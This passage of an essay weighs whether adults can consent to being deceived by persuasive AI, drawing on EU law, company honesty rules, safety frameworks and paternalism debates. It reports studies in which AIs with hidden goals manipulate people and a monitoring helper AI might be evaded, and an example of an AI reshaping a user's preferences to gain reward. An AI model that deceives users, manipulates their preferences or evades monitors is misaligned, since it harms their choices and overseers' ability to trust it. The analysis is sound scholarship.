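Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it only took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, member states had not finished choosing the authorities that would enforce the bans. Most of those consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, partly because they had little experience of applying it.

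The Commission also looked at a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an international economic organisation. It recorded 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025, but it draws mostly on news coverage and describes each incident only briefly, so the Commission often could not tell how the Act would classify them. The Commission concluded that the most harmful chatbots offering mental health support could fall under the existing bans, and decided to keep watching AI companions. It did not think a suggested ban on cloned voices in consumer apps met the threshold for prohibition. That ban would have been relevant to a trainee whose AI phones her in her sister's voice.

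By early October 2026, regulators had held their enforcement powers for about two months, so the guidelines' phishing example is a better guide to how the ban applies to fraud training than the absence of a fine would be.

### Whether every online consumer is vulnerable

Courts applying European consumer law also judge by the standard of an average person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The AI Act follows that approach. Its Article 5(1)(b) adds separate protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, but being lonely does not put someone in one of those groups.

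The law professor Natali Helberger and her colleagues think that this division between ordinary and vulnerable people fails online. In *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), a report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues describe a "digital asymmetry" between companies and their customers. A company designs the website or app where people make choices, records how they respond, and can keep adjusting the design until more of them buy. Customers see only the result and cannot study the company in return. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), Helberger, Sax and colleagues argue that vulnerability comes from this relationship and not from a customer's personal weaknesses, so anyone can be vulnerable online.

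This is similar to the argument from unequal ability, with two differences. A company can have this advantage without a very persuasive AI, because it comes from data and control over the app. And Helberger and colleagues are concerned with ordinary commerce, where customers haven't agreed to be deceived. Their argument explains why the assistant has more information about the trainee than she has about it, but not how often its lies would succeed.

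Critics could reply that a category that includes everyone doesn't help regulators decide whom to protect. The theory also has trouble explaining why people can validly agree to ordinary online purchases. Helberger and colleagues can answer both points because they mainly want to change companies' duties, not cancel customers' agreements. For example, they suggest requiring companies to prove their practices fair when a customer would struggle to prove them unfair. Judges in the cases about wives and their husbands' debts shifted the burden of proof for much the same reason.

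European law has moved some way towards this view. In 2021 guidance on consumer law, the Commission accepted that vulnerability can depend on someone's circumstances as well as lasting traits. In a 2024 case, the Court of Justice recognised that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. But neither created a presumption that every online consumer is vulnerable.

The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law on online consumer protection, could introduce such a presumption. In 2025, the Commission consulted the public on problems such as addictive design, "dark patterns" that steer people into choices they don't want, and personalised advertising that exploits their weaknesses. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The consultation focused on specific practices and didn't commit the Commission to digital asymmetry as a legal test. The Future of Privacy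 Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that EU law on data protection and online platforms also restricts manipulation, so some of these practices are already subject to other rules.

### Which honesty rules a user can relax

AI companies also write rules about what their own models may say. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says its model Claude should not tell even white lies, a stricter standard than most people hold themselves to. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, also tells models, by default, not to lie. Both documents distinguish users, who talk to the model, from the businesses that build products with it, which Anthropic calls operators and OpenAI calls developers.

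| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A user may permit | Role-play, persuasive writing and arguing one side | Lies told to that user |
| A business may not permit | Deceiving users into thinking they are talking to a human, or manipulating them against their interests | Steering users towards a hidden agenda of the model's own |
| Nobody may permit | Influence that bypasses someone's reasoning | The same steering, and political manipulation targeted at particular people |

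OpenAI's rules apparently let the trainee consent to being lied to, because a user may explicitly tell the model to lie to her. A developer can also change the default against lying, so the model could lie to a user who hasn't agreed to it. Other rules may still prevent the model from impersonating her bank.

Anthropic's constitution is less clear about her case. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, and a role-play the user has set up doesn't count as lying. One could describe the whole month as a role-play, since she chose it and knows its purpose. But in an ordinary role-play, she would know that a message from the "bank" was part of the story when she read it. The fraud course works only if she takes the message as sincere. Shiffrin's account of suspended contexts raises the same difficulty, because the trainee can't tell when the presumption of truthfulness no longer applies.

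Anthropic describes honesty as close to an absolute limit for Claude, but does not include it among the few it sets. Claude therefore has some room for judgement, and would need it to respond to the trainee's request.

Anthropic's constitution also says that people's ability to trust what AI systems tell them becomes more important as those systems become more capable and influential. It adds that questions about manipulation will matter more as AI systems gain "stronger epistemic advantages relative to humans", meaning that they know more and reason better. These points support greater caution as AI's advantage grows, but Anthropic doesn't conclude that people lose the ability to consent. The honesty rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* doesn't depend on how much more persuasive than people a model is.

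A rule that users can relax works only if the model has accurate information about what they agreed to. In the quiz experiment, for example, Claude's instructions overstated what quiz-takers had consented to. A model with only its instructions can't easily check whether a business is reporting a user's consent accurately, so someone else needs to keep a record of that consent.

### Whether to track the ability to manipulate

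Companies can also set limits based on what a model is able to do, even if it hasn't done it. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. A model would reach the highest level, "critical", if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion as medium risk, two levels below critical.

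In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with the risk through the *Model Spec*, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks a capability only if OpenAI can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe new harm that is sudden or impossible to undo. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much of the harm from persuasion would be gradual and hard to measure, so persuasion fits these criteria badly.

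Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The company was mainly concerned about people misusing such a model, and it presented the new level as putting its research on manipulation into practice. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level.

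OpenAI is right that persuasion is hard to measure. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini's success varied between topics and countries, so no single score would describe its ability. But OpenAI relies instead on rules about how a model should behave and investigations of misuse, neither of which requires anyone to find out how well the model could manipulate people if it tried. That omission matters for the fraud trainee, because she has asked her model to try.

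Even so, Google DeepMind's framework would do little to protect her directly. It addresses severe harm across society, and a model could take one woman's savings without causing harm near that level. It also doesn't commit the company to telling customers how often a model deceives people like them.

### Capability, conduct and harm

These rules have three different triggers, and each would treat her month of training differently.

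| What triggers the rule | Example | How it affects the trainee |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could do | Google DeepMind's level for manipulation | It may lead to safeguards before she joins, but only if the model is extremely capable |
| What the model does | Anthropic's honesty rules | They can apply even if she loses nothing |
| The harm that is likely to follow | Article 5(1)(a), which also requires manipulative or deceptive conduct | It probably applies if she could lose her savings, but not if she could lose only £10 |

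A rule based on capability can take effect before anyone is harmed. But capability is a poor guide to individual risk, because a very capable model may never deceive its users and a much weaker one could ruin someone who trusts it.

Rules about conduct are easier to check, since an inspector can often find a lie in a transcript without working out what harm it did. They may also forbid harmless things that people want, which is one reason to let users relax some of them. Article 50 of the AI Act contains a rule of this kind. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with it, whether or not anyone is harmed. A notice at the start of the month might be enough for the trainee, but it is less clear that it would cover a phone call in her sister's voice three weeks later.

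A rule based on harm allows the £10 exercise and forbids the one that puts her savings at risk. The argument from unequal ability leads to roughly the same result. Applying a harm rule means predicting the harm, but none of these rules expressly requires a company to measure how often its system deceives people who have agreed to be deceived. The closest thing to such a duty is the test in the European Commission's guidelines of whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it. A company that sold the course without testing how often people fell for its messages, or how much they lost, would struggle to show that it had taken those steps.

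## Which deceptions should stay prohibited despite consent

Neither the European ban nor the AI companies' rules settle how much a competent adult may agree to. There are at least four possible answers:

1. Consent alone: an informed adult may agree to any deception of herself.
2. Loss cap: she may agree only if something outside the conversation limits what the deception can cost her.
3. Persuasion threshold: nobody may deceive her, even with her agreement, using an AI whose measured advantage in persuasion is above a set level.
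4. Barred subjects: she may agree to be deceived, but not about the terms of her consent, the way to stop, or serious risks to her health or money. The AI also may not try to get her to widen the permission.

### The case for each answer

The best argument that consent alone is enough comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983). *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* compares a competent adult to a sovereign state. Within her own domain, which includes her body, privacy, property and major life decisions, her consent is both necessary and sufficient to make other people's treatment of her rightful. This authority doesn't come in degrees, just as one foreign fishing boat infringes a country's sovereignty as surely as a squadron of fighter jets does. On this view, the fraud trainee may risk her savings by agreeing to a month of fake messages for the same reason that she may risk them by opening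 a restaurant.

The difficulty is what "informed" means. If she only has to know that the AI will deceive her, she may consent to a risk she has badly misjudged. If she also needs a roughly correct estimate of the risk, this answer is much the same as the argument from unequal ability.

With a loss cap, nobody needs a forecast or has to judge her reasons for agreeing. But the cap can't limit the damage to her relationship with her sister. It also stops someone with an accurate forecast from risking more than the cap, so requiring a cap every time is stricter than the argument from unequal ability supports.

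A persuasion threshold would let regulators act before anyone is harmed, without asking what each customer understood. But the best evidence compares AI with other persuaders, and doesn't measure deception or people's ability to resist persuasion. A threshold could also make the same model legal at one setting and illegal at another, since slower, shorter replies were enough to remove the AI's lead over coached debaters.

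The argument for barring certain subjects is that lies about them undermine the consent that is supposed to permit them. If the AI may lie about the end date, the trainee can't know what she has agreed to. But listing every dangerous lie is hard. A lie about a parcel waiting at a depot seems harmless, but she could be hurt driving there on an icy road. An AI that improvises its lies would have to foresee such consequences.

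### Mill, Feinberg and the charge of paternalism

Every answer except consent alone may stop a competent adult from getting something she asked for. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic case against such interference. Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge only might collapse, he alone can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. Mill also allows the state to require warning labels on poisons, since no buyer could want to be unaware that a product is poisonous. His reasoning suggests telling the trainee how often the AI succeeds, then leaving the decision to her.

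Yet Mill also thinks that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. We normally respect people's voluntary choices because we value their liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that the person finds it desirable or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself gives up all his later choices. He can't leave, so his staying is no evidence that he finds slavery bearable. Mill concludes that liberty doesn't include being "free not to be free". He thinks the reasoning applies well beyond slavery, and doubts that any agreement should be irrevocable, except perhaps those about money.

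This supports barring lies about how to stop. If the trainee carries on knowing she can quit, that is some evidence the course still suits her. If the AI falsely convinces her that she has missed the deadline for quitting, she will carry on whether it suits her or not. Lies about the terms, or lies meant to widen her permission, also prevent her from deciding what happens to her. Barring these lies protects her choice, so it is less paternalistic than it first appears.

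Feinberg instead reads Mill's slavery example as a paternalistic exception to protect the man from extreme harm. If he is right, the example gives little support for a rule against lies whose only harm to the trainee is another week of irritating messages.

Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains Feinberg's distinction between hard and soft paternalism. Hard paternalism protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices, while soft paternalism protects them only from choices that aren't voluntary enough. Feinberg rejects hard paternalism and accepts soft paternalism. Coercion, haste, faulty reasoning and mistakes about relevant facts all make a choice less voluntary. The larger and more permanent the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

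If the trainee badly underestimates her chance of being deceived, her choice may be voluntary enough for her to risk £10 but not her savings. Feinberg's view therefore gives opponents of hard paternalism a reason to accept something like a loss cap.

But a different trainee might say, "I have no idea how likely I am to be deceived, and I accept that." She has made no factual mistake, so Feinberg's test might let her risk her savings, but the argument from unequal ability would not. The company may need time to find out which kind of customer it has. Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes an earlier version of Feinberg's view that allows temporary intervention to establish whether a choice is voluntary. The company could ask her for a forecast, show her the tested success rate, and wait a day before accepting her agreement.

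Arneson goes further and defends some hard paternalism. A seat-belt law takes very little freedom from drivers, while a government that dictates everyone's religion and way of life takes nearly all of it. He thinks it would be fanatical to refuse a slight interference that prevents enormous harm. A £10 cap looks more like the seat-belt law, because the trainee still gets her month of fake messages and her debriefing. Feinberg would reply that sovereignty can't be traded off this way. But he suggests that liberals who accept seat-belt laws could limit the protected domain to major life decisions, which probably wouldn't include a fraud course.

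Punishing only the company can still be paternalistic because, as Mill says of poisons, a ban on selling something also restricts the buyer's liberty. He was less certain about people who make a living by encouraging others to harm themselves, such as owners of gambling houses. His doubts are consistent with regulators' objection to firms selling binary options, which was that the firms gained what their customers lost.

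### Why a deceiver is different from a doctor

Like the cancer patients who misunderstood the risks of their trials, most people can't check their doctor's or lawyer's advice. The argument from unequal ability therefore seems to rule out much of medicine and law, unless deception undermines consent in a way that ordinary ignorance doesn't.

A surgeon who has done 500 operations can tell a patient how many went badly, which improves his estimate of the risk, but an AI with permission to deceive uses its skill to make the trainee's beliefs less accurate. The patient can also ask questions or get a second opinion. If the trainee tries to do the same, the AI may lie in its answers and give her reasons to distrust anyone else she asks.

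Some doctors lie about whether an operation is needed, and a patient may never discover that his was unnecessary. But nobody would say he validly consented if he agreed because of the lie. The example supports treating deception differently from ignorance.

If the company were honest about the terms, the success rate and how to stop, agreed deception would be more like ordinary expert advice. The argument is also no reason to reject someone's consent to advice from an honest AI just because the AI is far more persuasive than she is.

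### What people would lose

Restrictions on agreed deception would still allow most welcome uses of persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that people willingly accept persuasion from services that help them lose weight or learn a skill. These services don't need to create false beliefs. Fiction is mostly safe too, because readers of a novel know its events are invented. A harder case would be an interactive thriller that phones a player and convinces her the police are looking for her.

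Prohibition would do more harm to fraud training and research, especially if it applied to systems above a persuasion threshold. Criminals would ignore the threshold, so people trained only against weaker systems might become overconfident. Researchers also couldn't test how often the strongest systems deceive consenting volunteers, so nobody would learn whether the threshold was in the right place. An exemption for supervised research would solve the research problem but not the training problem. It would be more useful to treat a high persuasion score as a reason to test how well the system deceives people, and to set a lower loss cap until the results are in.

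A loss cap doesn't address every objection to deceptive or manipulative methods. El-Sayed and colleagues find some harm in the process of manipulation, whatever its outcome, as does the later study of Gemini. If the AI spends a month exploiting the trainee's fears for her sister, it may bypass her reasoning even if she loses no money.

It is unclear whether she can consent to that process. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that people can't consent to influence that is hidden from them. They call influence persuasion instead of manipulation if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it. The trainee falls somewhere in between, because she knows about the month but not about each message. The researchers admit it is hard to say in general how much someone has to know. They think a person could ask a recommendation system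 to influence her to learn more maths, but that influence would work even if she knew the purpose of every suggestion. They also warn that it may be unethical to respect some wishes people have about how a system influences them, which leaves room for prohibitions that consent can't lift.

### Slower replies and a second AI

Safeguards might make the trainee's consent valid by giving her a better chance of resisting. In the debating experiments, though, making the AI's replies slower and shorter only brought it down to the champions' level. Those limits would probably help less against fraud, because a fake bank alert may need only one sentence. The researchers also didn't test whether a slowed AI deceives people less often.

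A second AI could advise her during the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people, each of whom made four decisions after discussing them with an AI. They chose one of two job candidates, one of two business plans and one of three investment funds, and decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. In two of the four conversations, picked at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. In the other two, it tried to help.

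Half of the design added a helper called a warden. It read the conversation and could send the person private notes after each turn, but it couldn't block or change the other AI's messages. For example, it warned one person that her website project didn't require access to her whole home directory. It told another that the AI was using guilt and peer pressure to push a risky plan.

People's decisions matched the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the helper and 30.4% with it. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access, 38 for business plans and 19 for hiring, though the hiring difference could be due to chance. Everyone discussed their decisions with an AI, so some of the 65.4% might have made the same choice without one.

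The helper also gave false alarms. When the other AI was trying to help, people with the helper made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In some hiring conversations, the helper mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. In the investment task, it sometimes made people suspicious of an AI that was recommending the best fund. It did less harm in decisions about file access, because people often offered to share individual files instead of a whole folder.

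These figures allow a rough estimate of when a helper is worth having. Suppose all bad decisions are equally costly, and p is the share of conversations in which the other AI has a hidden goal. The helper prevents more bad decisions than it causes if:

35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p)

This is true when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative (p > 0.20). Most of the trainee's messages from her bank are genuine, so her share could be lower. But being robbed usually does more harm than ignoring good advice. If it is ten times as harmful, the helper is worthwhile when more than about one conversation in forty is manipulative.

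Even a useful helper would not keep the trainee safe for a whole month. If each attempt succeeded 30.4% of the time and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of ten succeeded. She would still need a limit on her losses, or a forecast based on tests of the deceiver and the helper together.

She also has to decide whether to trust the helper. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, but that doesn't show it deserved their trust. It changed many of their decisions, sometimes for the worse, so a dishonest helper could be dangerous. The company that sells the deception shouldn't run the helper, and nobody should give the helper permission to lie. Independent testers would need to publish how often it misses manipulation and how often it raises false alarms. Its notes should arrive in a separate app so that the deceiver can't imitate them.

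The helper doesn't have to be as capable as the deceiver. In the experiment with people, Wachowiak and colleagues gave the hidden goal to Gemini 3 Flash and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash as the helper. In their simulations, where AI models took the place of the people, the manipulative AI achieved its goal in 34.7% of conversations without a helper, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. The simulated people followed the helper's advice much more closely than the real ones did, so the simulations may overstate the protection. The published instructions for the manipulative AI also don't mention a helper. A manipulative AI that knew about the helper might turn the person against it, or write messages that the helper would fail to flag.

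In fraud training, a helper would be more useful if it ignored ordinary fakes and stepped in only when the AI lied about the terms, how to stop or a serious risk. If it exposed every fake, the trainee would have little to practise. The helper would advise the trainee during the deception, whereas the independent legal advice that banks arrange for a wife comes before she signs a guarantee.

### Three cases

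In the first case, a man spends an hour practising how to buy a used car from an AI. He uses play money, and the AI is allowed to lie about the car and other buyers. In the second, the fraud trainee's month involves her real bank accounts. In the third, a woman tells her assistant, "You may deceive me whenever it's for my own good", and sets no end date. In all three cases, the AI is above the persuasion threshold.

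| Case | Consent alone | Loss cap | Persuasion threshold | Barred subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of negotiation with play money | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A month of fraud with no limit on losses, after the company discloses its success rate | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same month with a £10 limit | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, except for lies about the barred subjects |
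| Open-ended deception "for my own good" | Disputed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed only in a narrower form |

Only the persuasion threshold forbids the negotiation exercise. Forbidding it seems too strict, because the exercise has the same limits as an acceptable bluffing game and the man risks nothing.

The answers split more evenly on the month of fraud training. Those who think consent is enough would let the trainee go ahead with no limit on her losses, once she knows the success rate. Those who argue from unequal ability might agree if she had used that rate to make a fair forecast for herself. A strict loss cap would still forbid the course, and so would a ban on deception that puts someone's money at serious risk. Better measurements wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which is about how far to protect people from risks they understand.

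A loss cap and a list of barred subjects both allow the course with a £10 limit, but they treat some lies differently. On the last day, the AI might tell the trainee that she had already agreed to a second month. She may not lose any more money, but the lie would extend the deception beyond what she agreed to. The AI might also persuade her to ask her bank for a higher limit to make the training more realistic. A cap fixed beforehand should prevent this, but many banks let customers change their own limits. Persuading her to widen her permission also raises the problem that persuasive AI recruiters create in research, because the AI would be obtaining the consent it relies on.

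Using real accounts also creates a risk that she will ignore genuine warnings. Suppose the AI, pretending to be her bank, tells her to ignore calls from the fraud department. The real fraud department then calls about a theft, and she hangs up. A £10 limit on payments to the training company doesn't cap her losses from the deception, because the thief can still take £3,000. A separate account for the exercise wouldn't solve this if she still ignored warnings about her main one. The AI would have to avoid lies that make her disregard genuine warnings.

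The open-ended permission is the hardest case for people who think consent alone is enough. On Arneson's account, Feinberg's view lets people give up even their future freedom if the choice is voluntary enough. But the woman doesn't know what the lies will be about, what harm they could do or when they will end, so it is hard to see how her choice could be voluntary enough if the standard rises with the possible harm. It is also unclear who decides what is good for her. Arneson imagines exaggerating the dangers of smoking to get his friend Sally to quit, which replaces her judgement of what matters with his. If the woman has asked for help to stop smoking, the AI's lies at least serve her own goal, but she gives up much more control if she lets it choose her goals too.

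Her approval afterwards is not a reliable test, because the AI may have changed what she approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man, Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob hates the idea, so the AI's first step scores −100 by his own standards. After that he likes conspiracy theories, and each further step scores +100. If the AI adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at the time, its total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. Over three or more steps, the AI therefore gets the highest total by changing him, even though he would have objected at the start.

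The example is about influencing what people want, with or without lies, but it shows why open-ended permission is riskier than permission for an hour or a month. More time makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the AI longer to benefit from them. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small for people to notice. But a short limit isn't always safer. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that looks further ahead may avoid clickbait because it can predict that its users will eventually lose trust.

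They also consider a cautious rule that lets the AI influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would judge the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their work and argues that influence on people's preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. That is a good reason not to forbid all influence, but a weaker defence of the open-ended permission, because an assistant that can't avoid influencing someone can still avoid lying to her.

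Even with certain subjects barred, the assistant wouldn't have to reject her request completely. It could offer a narrower, three-month permission that lets it hide plans for a surprise party or tell her during a run that the finish is closer than it is. If she asked whether the permission was still in force, it would have to answer truthfully.
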